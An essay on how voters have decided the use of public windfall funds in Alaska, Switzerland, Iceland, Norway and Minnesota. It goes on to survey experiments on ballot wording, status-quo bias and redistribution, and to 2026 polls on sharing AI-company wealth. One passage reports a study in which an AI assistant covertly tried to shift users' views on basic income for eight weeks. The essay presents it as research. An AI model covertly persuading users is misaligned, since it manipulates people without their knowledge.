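Alaskans voted in 1976 to put part of their state's oil income into a public investment fund, which has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. No other vote has led to anything as similar to the AI funds that OpenAI and Sanders have proposed. Like AI, Alaska's oil promised a large windfall that most recipients had done little to produce, and depended on technology that a few big companies controlled.

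The parallel with AI fails because the state owned Alaska's oil. The oil lay under state land, so companies paid the state to take it, and Alaskans were deciding what to do with money that was already public. AI companies belong to their shareholders, so a public fund would first have to get shares from them. AI companies can also move at least some of their business, while oil companies couldn't move the oil.

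| Place and year | What voters decided | What officials decided |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska, 1976 | To save at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and similar income | To pay a dividend from the returns |
| Alaska, 1999 (advisory) | Against spending the fund's earnings on government | To follow that advice at first, then to spend most of the payout on government |
| Switzerland, 2002 | Against both plans for surplus gold | To divide the proceeds by the existing formula |
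| Switzerland, 2006 | Against giving most central bank profits to pensions | To give pensions the federal share of the gold money |
| Iceland, 2012 (advisory) | For declaring natural resources national property | To leave the constitution as it was |
| Minnesota, 2026 | To pay schools more from a land and mineral fund | To put the question on the ballot |
| Norway | No vote | To create an oil fund and spend its returns through the budget |

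### Alaska's vote to save

Governor Jay Hammond first proposed saving 10% of Alaska's mineral income, including taxes on oil production. The legislature raised the share to at least 25% but left out the production taxes, so the fund received mainly what the state earned as a landowner. The state could invest the saved money but not spend it. Voters approved the amendment by 75,588 to 38,518, or 66%, according to Ballotpedia's *Alaska Ballot Proposition 2, Permanent Fund Amendment (1976)*.

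Hammond wanted to save for future generations and keep politicians from wasting the money, according to the state Supreme Court's ruling on the fund in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (Winfree, 2017). The ballot summary stated that the fund's income would be available for the legislature to spend unless a law provided otherwise, and it didn't mention a dividend. One newspaper listed direct payments and hydroelectric dams among the possible uses. Voters approved the fund, which left legislators to decide how to spend its income.

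Cole argues in *The Permanent Fund at 50* that timing was essential, because the money had not yet arrived in 1976 and people found it easier to do without. An AI fund would have worse timing, because anyone who bought Anthropic stock in November has already paid for some of the profits a public fund would take.

In 1980 Alaska's legislature approved a dividend that rose with each year a person had lived in the state. The plan would have benefited longtime residents at the expense of newcomers, which resembles the coalitions that voting theory predicts. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that the plan violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and the state sent each eligible resident $1,000 that year. The equal payments that people most often praise in Alaska's dividend therefore came from a court ruling rather than a public vote.

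State law sets out a formula for the dividend. It takes 21% of the fund's net income over the past five years and divides half of that among eligible residents:

21% × 5 years of income × 50% = 52.5% of an average year's income

### The 1999 advisory vote

By 1999 the fund held $26 billion, but falling oil production and prices had left a gap of about $1 billion in a $2.3 billion state budget. Deseret News' *Alaska voters reject plan to tap trust fund* reports that Governor Tony Knowles, a Democrat, tried to bring back the state income tax, abolished in 1980, and that the state Senate unanimously refused. Legislators then held an advisory vote on using some of the fund's earnings.

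The full plan appears in the Alaska Legislature's *An Act Relating to income of the Alaska Permanent Fund* (1999). It promised every eligible resident at least $1,700 in 1999 and again in 2000, then about $1,340 a year, growing with the fund. It also ruled out an income tax as part of the plan. The 1998 dividend had been $1,540.88, so voters could expect two larger checks followed by smaller ones. The ballot question asked only whether, after paying dividends, the state should use part of the fund's earnings to help balance its budget.

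Voters rejected the plan by 153,996 to 30,994 (83% to 17%), according to Ballotpedia's *1999 ballot measures*. Knowles and most of the Republican-controlled legislature had backed it. Supporters ran a $552,000 campaign, and oil companies gave a third of the money. *Off the record*, a state senator's newsletter (Elton, 1999), described the two sides as establishment and anti-establishment. Opponents agreed on little besides voting no. Conservatives wanted spending cuts, environmentalists wanted higher taxes on oil drillers, and advocates for the poor objected that a smaller dividend would hurt poor families most.

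A statement in the Alaska Legislature's records, apparently from this campaign, called the proposal a "Permanent Fund Dividend INCOME Tax". But income taxes usually take more from people who earn more, whereas cutting the dividend from $1,700 to $1,340 would have cost a family of four $1,440 a year, whatever its income. That is 7.2% of an income of $20,000 and less than 0.1% of an income of $2 million. Poorer Alaskans had a good financial reason to vote no, even if they felt no special attachment to existing law.

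The vote may not have gained them much. The formula paid $1,850 in 2001 but only $846 in 2005, after share prices fell. Its payments over those five years came to about $6,260, compared with $6,700 for five payments of $1,340. The plan's payments would also have varied with the fund, so it is unclear whether the plan would have paid more.

The 1999 ballot offered only one way to close the budget gap, so legislators could not tell from its rejection which alternative voters preferred. When a later governor, Mike Dunleavy, wanted an advisory vote on the dividend, Persily's *Advice to Gov. Mike Dunleavy* compared this to asking 12-year-olds whether they wanted more candy or more homework. The comparison is a little harsh on the 1999 ballot, which did describe what the state would do with the money.

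### The veto and the court ruling

In 2016 Alaska's legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, following the formula in state law. Governor Bill Walker, facing another budget gap, vetoed about half of it, and each eligible resident received $1,022. One sitting and two former legislators sued, arguing that the formula entitled residents to the full amount.

The case depended on a clause in Alaska's constitution that stops the state from reserving revenue for a special purpose. The founders wanted legislators to weigh every use of public money against the others each year. The 1976 amendment made an exception for the money going into the fund. The three plaintiffs argued that the exception also covered the income coming out. The amendment sent that income to the general budget "unless otherwise provided by law", and they argued that the dividend formula was such a law.

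The court disagreed in August 2017. It thought the phrase only allowed legislators to keep the income somewhere other than the general budget. It also found nothing in what voters had read in 1976, including the ballot summary, a column by Hammond and newspaper reports, to suggest that they were giving legislators such a broad power. The legislature must therefore approve the dividend every year, and the governor can veto it. Sanders's AI dividend would depend on Congress in the same way.

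The legislature has set the dividend in budget negotiations since 2017, according to Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024). Fortune (2025) reported that residents received $1,000 in 2025, compared with about $3,800 under the old formula. The 2026 payment is $1,200, including $200 for energy costs, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). Persily (2026) reported that legislators added the $200 because the war between the United States and Iran had raised oil prices and the state's oil income. Sabbatini, a reporter in Juneau, noted that the 2025 dividend was, after inflation, the smallest since 1982. The 2026 dividend is worth slightly less without the energy payment.

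Dunleavy's budget for the coming year included $2.365 billion for full dividends under the formula, which would have left a deficit of $1.5 billion, according to the Juneau Independent. Paying $1,000 each to about 620,000 people costs $620 million.

Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026) put the fund at $91.9 billion. By its figures, about one-sixth of the year's payout went to dividends and the rest to government. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters opposed spending the fund's earnings on government, and there has been no statewide vote on the question since.

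Alaska's fund holds about $124,000 for each resident. Sanders's proposed fund would hold about $20,600 for each American, based on his office's estimate of $7 trillion. Alaskans still receive only about $1,000 each, because legislators need the rest for public services and can take it.

### How a payment becomes the fallback

In 1976, the state would have spent all its oil income if voters had rejected the measure, and two-thirds of them preferred to save some. By 1999, a "no" vote preserved a check that almost everyone received. Romer and Rosenthal's model implies that when the existing arrangement is this popular, a sponsor has a harder time winning approval for any other use of the money.

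Surveys suggest that Alaskans grew more attached to the dividend over time. Harstad (2017), in *Executive Summary of Findings from a Survey of Alaska Voters*, reported on telephone interviews with 1,004 voters. Asked how to pay for government if they had to choose, 58% preferred a state tax and 27% using the fund. In the same survey, 64% said they would rather raise state income taxes than end the dividend, up from 29% in 1984, according to Omidyar Network, a funder of the survey's sponsor.

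Belief in public ownership grew only slightly over the same period. In 1984, 78% agreed that residents, as the fund's owners, were entitled to equal shares of its earnings, and 84% agreed in 2017. The proportion who called the checks an important source of income for people in their community rose much more, from 48% to 79%. This suggests that receiving the money did more to build support than the argument that the oil belonged to everyone.

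There are reasons to discount the figures. The Economic Security Project, which commissioned the 2017 survey, promotes guaranteed income, and by 1984 Alaska had been without an income tax for only four years. AARP, an organization for older Americans, found that its Alaska members supported, by a 15-point margin, capping the dividend to help balance the budget. Most of them strongly supported higher taxes on oil companies, which they would not have to pay themselves.

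Election results suggest a weaker attachment to the dividend than the 2017 survey does. In the 2026 race for governor, the Republican Bernadette Wilson promised in her official candidate statement to restore the dividend set by the formula, which would have been nearly $4,000 a person. She lost to Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, a Democrat (Stone, 2026, *Alaska elects Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins governor*). He had told Heckart (2026) that he favored a "reasonable, sustainable" dividend, and as a legislator he had supported $1,000 to $2,000. People choose a governor for many reasons, so her loss is not a direct measure of support for the dividend.

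Alaskans may soon vote again on the fund's constitutional rules. According to *The fiscal amendment* (Keithley, 2026), Kreiss-Tomkins intends to push for an amendment and has said he would consider guaranteeing a dividend as part of a wider compromise that also raised new revenue. Keithley, who campaigns for the dividend, wants the constitution to reserve half of the fund's yearly payout for residents. Dunleavy proposed a similar split starting in 2028, according to *Governor Dunleavy introduces fiscal plan legislation* (Alaska Governor's Office).

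Half of a $3.8 billion payout would give each recipient about $3,060, which is about $740 less than the formula's $3,800 but about $2,060 more than the $1,000 legislators have actually been paying. The result of such a vote could therefore depend on which amount voters expected to get if the proposal failed.

Minnesota's Permanent School Fund pays schools instead of sending checks to individuals. The state set up the fund at its founding with 8.6 million acres of land, and the fund still includes mineral rights (Kritzer, 2026, *Election 2026*). In November 2026, voters agreed to pay schools more from the fund each year (Dernbach, 2026, *Minnesota voters approve school funding boost without raising taxes*), raising the yearly payout from 2.5% to 4.5% (Miiskogihmiiwan P.C., 2026, *Minnesota Voters Decide on Permanent School Fund Constitutional Amendment*).

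The amendment passed even though Minnesota counts a blank ballot as a no. Voters were also reminded on the ballot that the fund supports schools without raising income or property taxes. Paying out more now may leave less for future pupils, but nobody lost income they were used to, whereas Alaskans in 1999 were asked to give up part of their own checks to support public services.

### Switzerland's surplus gold

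Around 2000 the Swiss National Bank, the country's central bank, no longer needed about 1,300 tonnes of its gold. It sold this gold over the next few years for about 21 billion francs, nearly 3,000 francs per resident. The gold already belonged to a public institution, so this dispute was also over how to divide public money.

The right-wing SVP proposed an initiative to give the surplus to the state pension fund. Parliament made a counter-proposal that would have preserved the money and divided the returns equally among pensions, the cantons and a new humanitarian foundation. In September 2002 voters rejected both proposals, though each won more than 45% of the vote.

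In 2005 officials fell back on the constitutional rule for the central bank's distributed profits, which gives at least two-thirds to the cantons and the rest to the federal government. The cantons received about 14 billion francs from the gold and the federal government about 7 billion, a split that neither ballot proposal would have produced.

Voters were allowed to approve both proposals, but someone who wanted all the money to go to pensions might have voted against the three-way split to help the initiative, even if they preferred the split to the existing formula. If enough people on either side did this, they helped bring about the result they liked least. Alternatively, most voters may have been content with the existing formula, since the cantons pay for schools and hospitals.

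Left-wing parties and trade unions tried again with an initiative to give the central bank's future profits to pensions, apart from 1 billion francs a year for the cantons. About 58% of voters rejected it in September 2006. Opponents argued that it would take money from the cantons and put political pressure on the central bank to make profits.

Parliament had also made it easier to vote no by deciding that, if the initiative failed, the federal government's 7 billion francs of gold money would go to the pension fund. Voters who cared about pensions knew the fund would gain something either way. AI companies could use the same tactic by donating a small stake early.

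The cantons would clearly have lost money under the 2006 initiative, and their governments could campaign against it. No group stood to lose as obviously from the thirteenth pension payment, which passed in 2024.

### Iceland's vote on a principle

Fish are Iceland's most contested natural resource. The law defines the stocks as the common property of the nation, but private companies hold the fishing quotas and can sell them. After the country's banks collapsed in 2008, a council of citizens drafted a new constitution, and in October 2012 parliament asked voters six questions about it. One was whether the constitution should declare natural resources that were not privately owned to be national property. About 83% said yes, on a turnout of about half the electorate.

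The vote was advisory, and parliament did not adopt the new constitution. Two successive parliaments, with an election in between, must approve any amendment to Iceland's constitution, so supporters had to pass the draft before the April 2013 election. Opponents prolonged the debate, and the bill never reached a final vote. The parties that won the election had little interest in reviving it.

The new government also cut the fees that fishing companies pay for using the stocks. About 35,000 people signed a petition against the cut, in a country of about 320,000, but the president signed the law instead of sending it to a referendum. In 2025 another government raised the fees, also through parliament. The public's share therefore depended on who won elections, and the 83% vote did not settle the fees or who owned the quotas.

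The question excluded anything privately owned, which made it easy to agree with. Yes voters could all support national ownership in principle and still disagree about whether a fishing quota was private property. The same wording would cover almost nothing in AI, because private investors own most AI companies.

### Norway's fund without a vote

Norway's parliament created the country's oil fund by law in 1990, without a referendum, and the government made the first deposit in 1996. At the end of 2024 the fund held about 19.7 trillion kroner, or about 3.5 million for each Norwegian. It pays no dividend to individuals. The government spends part of the fund each year through the national budget, under a guideline that ties spending to the expected return. Politicians estimated that return at 4% in 2001 and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017.

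Norway shows that a large fund can last without the protection of a public vote or yearly payments to citizens. Hammond worried in 1976 that politicians would waste the money, and Alaska's voters responded by putting the savings out of the legislature's reach. Norway's parliament could spend its fund by an ordinary majority but has let it grow. The main parties' agreement on the spending rule has probably protected the fund more than any legal barrier. A country whose parties disagreed about AI wealth might not be able to rely on the same restraint.

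Norway is also a closer match than Alaska for taking money from private companies. The fund's income comes largely from a 78% tax on oil companies' profits, as well as from the state's own shares in oil fields. But the state owned the oil under the seabed before any company drilled for it. The oil companies agreed to the state's terms in return for permission to drill, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic made no similar agreement when they began training models.

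## Experiments on ballot wording, defaults and earned versus unearned gains

The votes on oil money, taxes and guaranteed incomes each happened once, and their results had several possible causes. Nobody can rerun Alaska's 1999 vote with a different question on the ballot. Survey experiments come closer to doing this by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the same question, so a large enough difference in the answers can be attributed to the change in the question.

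### Ballot wording

Some of the largest wording effects come from questions about rights. In an experiment summarized by The Journalist's Resource, Hastings and Cann asked people to vote on a ban on same-sex marriage. About 39% voted yes when it was titled "Eliminate the Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry", compared with slightly more than 50% when it was titled "Protect Marriage".

Ballot wording sways people less when they know who supports a measure. In 2010 the political scientist Craig Burnett and a colleague had 6,101 people from a national panel vote on two hypothetical measures, one on same-sex marriage and one on public funding for abortion. They randomly varied the ballot text and told some participants which prominent interest groups had taken sides. The text changed votes, but much less among people who saw the endorsements. *Ballot Language Wars Reshape Major Referendums Before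 a Single Vote Is Cast* (Lucas, 2026), an article on a conservative news site, quotes Burnett as saying that the researchers chose issues on which most voters should have been hard to persuade. In a smaller follow-up, only 6% of participants clicked on a link to the full text of the measure.

Before California's 2010 election, a court ordered changes to the ballot text of two propositions, but Fresno County mistakenly printed the old version. *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior* used this mistake to test the effect of wording on real voters, comparing the county with the rest of the state. The wording affected the vote on Proposition 22, a little-noticed measure about dividing tax revenue between state and local government, but not on Proposition 23, a heavily advertised attempt to overturn the state's global warming law. Fresno was not chosen at random, so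 the comparison depends on correctly accounting for how its residents usually vote.

A vote on taking shares from AI companies would draw heavy advertising and many endorsements, as California's billionaire tax did, so the ballot title would probably change fewer votes than it does in a survey. Whoever writes the title would have more influence over a less publicized measure, such as one changing how an existing fund pays out its money.

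Wording can also keep a measure off the ballot. Lucas describes a 2026 initiative in Massachusetts to cut the state income tax from 5% to 4%, which had 66% support in one poll. The attorney general's summary said the tax rate on long-term capital gains would not change. Opponents sued, arguing that the rate would fall, and in June the state's highest court ruled that the summary was significantly misleading and blocked the vote. A measure on AI-generated wealth would run a similar risk, because the rules for taxing shares are hard to summarize in a few lines.

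### Preference for the existing arrangement

A ballot title can also affect which arrangement voters regard as normal. "Eliminate the right" presents same-sex marriage as an existing right, while "protect marriage" presents a ban on it as the way things have always been. In *Status Quo Bias in Ballot Wording*, Barber, Gordon and colleagues randomly assigned different ballot wordings for five policies affecting minority groups. They found that status-quo bias changed the yes vote by 5 to 8 percentage points, and that the least informed people were the most affected.

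Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, provided the classic evidence for the bias itself. They gave 486 students a set of imaginary decisions, such as how to split a safety budget between better cars and better highways. Some students saw a plain list of options. Others saw the same options but learned that one of them was the current arrangement. If *N* is the percentage who chose an option from the plain list, the results across all the questions roughly fit two formulas:

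Support as the existing arrangement = 17 + 0.83 × *N*

Support as an alternative = 0.83 × *N*

An option that half the students would choose from a plain list of two therefore gets about 59% if it is already in place and 41% if it is not. The difference is always 17 points. Among Washington State's voters, support for a tax on high earners was about 22 points higher in 2026, when it was already law, than support for a similar proposal in 2010. A bias as large as the students' would account for 17 of those points, while the 5 to 8 points that Barber and colleagues found would account for about a third at most.

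It is hard to know which figure is more accurate. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found a weaker bias when people had strong preferences, as many voters do about taxes. But they also expected the bias to be stronger outside the classroom, where people have lived with the existing arrangement and may feel committed to it. Their students had nothing at stake and often didn't notice that one option had a special label.

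Another of their questions bears on how large a public stake in AI companies voters might want. Students played a water commissioner who had to share out water between a town and farmers during a drought. They learned how much the previous commissioner had given the town in an earlier drought, and that amount differed between groups:

| Previous allocation to the town (acre-feet) | Average allocation students chose |
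|---|---|
| 100,000 | 153,000 |
| 200,000 | 183,000 |
| 300,000 | 200,000 |

Raising the starting point by 200,000 raised the students' choice by 47,000, or about a quarter as much. This changes the earlier argument that AI companies could protect themselves by donating a small stake. In the example based on Romer and Rosenthal's model, a 5% donation lowered the largest stake that would pass from 40% to 35%. But suppose the donation also raises the stake that the median voter wants by a quarter of 5 points, from 20% to 21.25%. The limit is then:

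2 × 21.25 − 5 = 37.5%

The donation would still help the companies, but only half as much. People might also get used to public ownership and want more of it, as Alaskans became more attached to their dividend.

*Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) repeated four of the original questions with two groups of American online workers, of 311 and 316 people. The result held for three of the questions and was strongest for the safety budget, the closest of them to a ballot question. In the first group, the odds of choosing a given budget split were at least 2.47 times as high when it was the current split as when it was an alternative. At that ratio, an option that 25% of people would choose as an alternative would get about 45% as the current split. But participants had to identify the current arrangement correctly before they could answer, which probably made them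 more aware of it than many voters would be.

The effect mostly disappeared when people were choosing a car's color. Xiao and colleagues point out that changing the color of a car on order costs almost nothing and the result is certain, whereas changing jobs or budgets might have hidden costs. If that explains the difference, some of the apparent bias in the other questions is ordinary caution.

Results on actual ballot issues are less consistent. Robinson and Warshaw (2023), in *AAPOR 2022 Ballot Measure Status Quo Bias Survey Experiments*, tested questions on Medicaid, guns, marijuana and parental consent for abortion, showing different people an ordinary poll question, a question that mentioned current law, or the language of a ballot measure. They concluded that status-quo bias probably explains only some of the gap between polls and election results, and that it doesn't always work in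 the expected direction. Morisi, Colombo and De Angelis (2019), in *Who is afraid of a change?*, reminded some voters during a real referendum campaign that a reform would change the existing arrangement, and reported that support for the status quo differed with ideology. A single correction, such as adding 11 points to the support for any new tax, is therefore unlikely to be right for every electorate.

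*Ballot Initiatives and Status Quo Bias* (2021) offers another explanation, based on two survey experiments. It argues that uninformed voters don't simply default to voting no, and that arguments against a measure work better than arguments for it because people give more weight to negative information. This could explain why the no side won each time in Washington. In 2010 opponents could warn about a new tax, and in 2024 and 2026 the taxes' supporters were on the no side and could warn about what schools would lose. The explanation fits less easily with California's vote to keep higher rates on top earners, which required a yes, although supporters there could also warn about cuts.

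### Telling wording, bias and caution apart

If voters rejected a public AI fund by 55% to 45%, researchers could not tell from the count alone whether voters disliked the ballot title, preferred what they already had, or thought the fund was too risky. An experiment could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time.

| Explanation | What researchers would change | Expected result |
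|---|---|---|
| Wording effect | The description, while the measure and current law stay the same | Support depends on the description |
| Status-quo bias | Whether the fund already exists, with no cost or risk in switching | Support is higher if it already exists |
| Reasonable caution | The cost or risk, for example by adding a guarantee or an end date | Support rises as the risk falls |

The classic experiments don't completely separate the effect of wording from the effect of a default. In a question about dividing a safety budget between two programs, the plain version offered a choice of percentages. When one split was already in place, the alternatives became proposals to decrease spending on one program and increase it on the other. Some people may have reacted to the word "decrease" and not to the existing split. An existing arrangement can also be useful evidence. For example, a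 new water commissioner might sensibly assume that the last one knew how much water the town needed.

Voters could reasonably be cautious about AI because share prices may fall, companies may move, or Congress may spend the money on something other than dividends. Those who vote no for these reasons should become more favorable if the measure addresses them, while those with status-quo bias would still object. A third group, like many opponents of guaranteed income, may object on principle to paying people who could work.

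### Information about inequality

A voter may also say no because of a factual mistake. Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015) tested this in *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* with about 10,000 American online workers. Half of the just over 4,000 participants in the main experiment entered their household income, then saw where it placed them in the national distribution and how much they would be earning if incomes had grown equally since 1980. Other screens covered top tax rates and economic growth, and the small share of estates that pay estate tax.

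Information about inequality raised the share of people who called it a "very serious problem" by more than 35%, an increase equal to about a third of the gap between liberals and conservatives on the question. But support for higher top tax rates, a higher minimum wage and food stamps barely moved. This weakens the idea that voters will tax the rich more once they learn how unequal incomes have become. Similarly, support for redistribution in the United States did not rise after the 1970s even though inequality did.

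The estate tax was the exception. Support for raising it more than doubled, and the effect was almost unchanged a month later. Participants were also more likely to say they would petition a senator about it. They had badly overestimated how many families pay the tax, and correcting that mistake probably changed their views.

This suggests that telling voters who would pay can help a tax on AI-generated wealth, but only if they are wrong about who would pay. Colorado's ballot showed voters that most of them would save money under its graduated income tax, and the measure passed narrowly. In California, most people presumably already understood who would pay the billionaire tax. Supporters needed to change the belief that it would later spread to ordinary retirement accounts, which a chart of who pays now can't disprove.

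Distrust of government explains part of the weak response to the other facts. More than 89% of participants agreed that politicians in Washington work to enrich themselves and their largest donors. In a follow-up experiment, Kuziemko and colleagues lowered participants' trust further by asking about subjects such as lobbyists and the Wall Street bailout. Support fell for every anti-poverty policy except the minimum wage, which doesn't require the government to handle money.

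An AI dividend would depend heavily on the government handling money. Kuziemko and colleagues cite a study in which many people preferred fuel standards to a gasoline tax with a rebate because they didn't trust the government to pay the rebate. Such distrust is sometimes justified, as Alaska's legislators have for years paid far less than the dividend formula prescribes. A law requiring AI companies to issue shares directly to citizens' own accounts might reduce this distrust, although citizens could sell the shares and lose the future income.

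Showing people what a program does for a family also helped. When Kuziemko and colleagues described the problems of a family at the poverty line, participants became more concerned, but their policy views hardly changed. When they also showed how much the minimum wage and food stamps provided, support for the minimum wage and most of the other programs rose. Similarly, a campaign for an AI fund might win more support by showing what the payment would buy a household than by describing how rich the founders have become.

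### Earned and unearned gains

People's views about inequality depend on what caused it. In an experiment by the Norwegian economists Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden and several colleagues, two workers did the same job, and one received $6 while the other received nothing. A third person, who gained nothing either way, could then move some of the money. Some third parties learned that a lottery had picked the winner, and others learned that the winner had been more productive. Both Americans and Norwegians moved more money when luck was the cause, but Americans accepted more inequality.

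Kuziemko and colleagues mention economic models that extend this idea to whole countries. In these models, voters choose low taxes if most of them believe success comes from effort and high taxes if most believe it comes from luck, so two otherwise similar countries could settle at very different levels of redistribution.

How a campaign explains the origin of AI-generated wealth could therefore matter as much as the size of the dividend. Voters who see that wealth as the reward for a difficult invention would probably want to take less of it. There is a good case for that view, since engineers built the models and investors risked large sums when the companies' prospects were unclear.

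Luck is also a plausible explanation for AI wealth. When Anthropic's value rose sharply in 2026, a shareholder who did nothing gained as much per share as one who worked on the models. A campaign that emphasized these unearned gains would probably win more support for sharing them than one that attacked the companies' founders as undeserving.

If AI companies built their models from everyone's data, the public is an unpaid contributor, and the case for sharing the wealth doesn't depend on the founders being lucky. Even a voter who thinks people should keep what they earn could accept this argument. But people didn't contribute equally. A programmer who published thousands of lines of code gave more than someone who never went online, so paying people for their data doesn't lead naturally to an equal dividend. The argument also barely applies to the profits of a chipmaker like Nvidia.

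These experiments also don't test whether people would share with someone who chose not to work. Both workers in the experiment had done the job, so the one with nothing was as deserving as anyone could be in that setting. An unconditional payment would also go to people who choose not to work, so a voter could believe that AI fortunes are mostly luck and still prefer to spend the money on schools or pensions.

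### Learning about job losses

In the years before ChatGPT, the political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three survey experiments with American workers to test whether people who learn that AI may take their jobs want more redistribution. She told some of them about the effects of automation on employment. The information convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, but it didn't change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. This matches the findings on inequality, where people also accepted that there was a problem without changing their minds about what the government should do.

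A later study, *What is Work For?* (2026), analyzed answers from about 5,700 people in four countries. People who thought AI was harming jobs in their industry tended to want more redistribution, whether they valued work for its own sake or saw it mainly as a way to earn money. The study describes the analysis as "relational, not causal". People who already favor redistribution may be quicker to conclude that AI is harming workers.

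Reading about job losses is also a weak substitute for losing a job. Participants in Zhang's experiments went back to the same work afterward, and a survey can't reproduce months without pay or the effects of mass layoffs on a town. The null result is good evidence that warnings about AI won't change many votes by themselves, but much weaker evidence of how people would vote during mass unemployment.

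### What a survey can't show about a campaign

Most of these experiments last a few minutes and measure opinions immediately. An effect may fade by election day, or it may grow as people hear the same message repeatedly. The estate tax result was unusual in lasting a month, and no one presented participants with opposing arguments during that time.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested a longer period. In this field experiment, people spent eight weeks using an AI assistant that covertly tried to change their views, mainly on universal basic income, and they answered weekly survey questions. One of the final questions was about a federal payment of $1,500 a month to every adult citizen. The assistant had little effect, so repetition is not enough to change many minds on the subject, at least when the persuasion is covert and comes from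 one source.

In a real campaign, unlike in a survey experiment, both sides argue in public and people hear from organizations they trust. No survey experiment can show how much of the late fall in support for California's billionaire tax came from advertising. Burnett told Lucas that researchers would need "a simulated Florida where we can run two elections" to be sure that ballot wording had changed a result.

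The people and companies who would pay also respond to the campaign, as California's billionaires did. In a vote on AI-generated wealth, companies could donate a small stake, threaten to move their research abroad or raise wages for the workers most likely to vote yes. Researchers can ask about any of these responses in a survey, but they have to guess in advance which ones companies would choose.

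## Polls on sharing AI wealth and what campaigns do to support

In 2026, pollsters began asking Americans directly about sharing AI-generated wealth, and in the best-known poll more than two-thirds were in favor. Support was much lower on other questions, and ballot measures usually get less support in the vote than in their early polls.

### The 69% result

The figure newspapers quoted most comes from Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). The polling company questioned 1,690 American adults on June 18 and 19 and weighted the sample to match the population on age, income, past vote and other characteristics. It asked whether they supported a proposal to make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". A random half of the sample read that the proposal came from "a Senator", and the other half read that it came from Bernie Sanders.

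| Answer | "A Senator" (849 people) | Sanders (841 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 21% | 24% |
| Somewhat support | 48% | 40% |
| Somewhat oppose | 20% | 21% |
| Strongly oppose | 12% | 15% |
| Total support | 69% | 64% |

The margin of error for each half is about 4 points, so the apparent effect of Sanders's name could be due to chance. The effect was larger among Republicans, whose support fell from 59% to 48%, according to Verasight's own summary, *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). Without the name, 82% of Democrats and 77% of independents were in favor.

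Most of the support was lukewarm, and respondents had no way to say that they were unsure. Elsewhere in the survey, on three questions about AI safety and regulation, Verasight did offer such an answer, and between 33% and 56% of people chose it. If a third of the sample had been unsure about the stock transfer, and had come equally from both sides, support would have been 46% without anyone changing their mind:

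69% × 2/3 = 46%

The question also left out nearly everything a campaign would be about, such as who would run the fund, whether citizens would receive any money, and what would happen to the value of existing shares, including those in retirement accounts. Schena similarly wrote that a public fund owning AI stock would require many hard choices. In the published order, the question came after others about job losses, cyberattacks and biological weapons, which may have made people more inclined to be tough on AI companies.

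The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half of the big AI companies* objected to the wording, arguing that people respond differently to a question about "forced" transfers than to one that spells out the trade-offs. The article is wrong about the word, since the questionnaire says "require", but right that the question leaves out the trade-offs.

### Polls with lower figures

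Two weeks earlier, the same company asked about 1,000 adults to tick every AI policy on a list that they would ask their policymakers to adopt. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports that a tax-and-dividend idea came first, but with only 39.9%, and that just 8.7% wanted the government to do nothing. Such a list probably understates support, because people tick what they care about and skip ideas they would accept if asked. Together, the two results suggest that a large minority actively wants to share AI wealth and that many others will agree when a pollster asks them about it.

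Poll results on government ownership of companies depend even more on wording. In late August 2025, shortly after the Trump administration took a stake in the chipmaker Intel, Napolitan News Service's *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (2025) reported that 23% of voters thought it appropriate for the government to take a significant share of a private company. The next day, The Washington Times (2025) reported a survey of 600 people in which 71% backed government stakes in American companies. The polling firm presented that result as support for competing with China. The two results differ by 48 points, although both polls were about the same policy in the same month.

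In July 2026 CNBC reported that voters were wary of government ownership in companies, according to a summary by the newsletter Opinion Today (2026). Verasight had obtained its 69% result earlier. Voters evidently prefer the phrase "a fund owned by the American public" to "the government", although the government would run the fund.

Even Democrats may be less enthusiastic than the 82% suggests. *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026), an article from People's Policy Project, a think tank that favors public ownership, describes a September poll of Democratic voters that its author commissioned. Majorities supported public ownership and operation of health care, the electrical grid and railroads. On AI, the article says only that far more people supported the idea than opposed it. The two polls don't contradict each other, because operating AI companies goes further than holding half their stock,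 but an opponent of Sanders's bill would certainly call it a government takeover.

### A survey with arguments on both sides

A much larger survey, CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), came closer to the conditions of a campaign. It tested 79 economic policies with the polling firm Blue Rose Research. For each policy, respondents read one very short argument in favor and one against, then had to support or oppose it. CSAIP is an American policy group that wants to "ensure that the gains from AI flow to all Americans", so it would welcome results that favor sharing them.

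Sixty-one policies still had more support than opposition after the arguments. CSAIP reports results as net support, which is the percentage in favor minus the percentage against. Since nobody could be undecided, net support converts directly into a vote share:

| Net support | Share in favor | Number of policies |
|---|---|---|
| +40 or more | 70% or more | 12 |
| +15 to +40 | 57.5% to 70% | 36 |
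| 0 to +15 | 50% to 57.5% | 13 |
| No net support | 50% or less | 18 |

Policies for workers, such as retraining and compensation for people who lose their jobs to AI, polled significantly better than taxes, income support or public ownership. This fits the ballot results on guaranteed income, where voters who rejected unconditional cash often said it would discourage work. CSAIP also found strong support for making AI companies responsible for the disruption they cause. Many Americans may therefore want the companies to pay, but prefer that the money go to displaced workers rather than to a dividend for everyone.

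Policies that mentioned AI appear to have won majority support less often than the general policies CSAIP included as a baseline. Of the 48 policies that mentioned AI, 31 had majority support, compared with 30 of the other 31 if CSAIP counted majorities the same way throughout. Mentioning AI is unlikely to be the whole reason for the difference, because many of the general policies were probably familiar ideas, while the AI policies included newer ones such as "data dividends". Supporters of AI-specific measures might still do better by proposing a familiar program and paying for it with a tax on AI companies.

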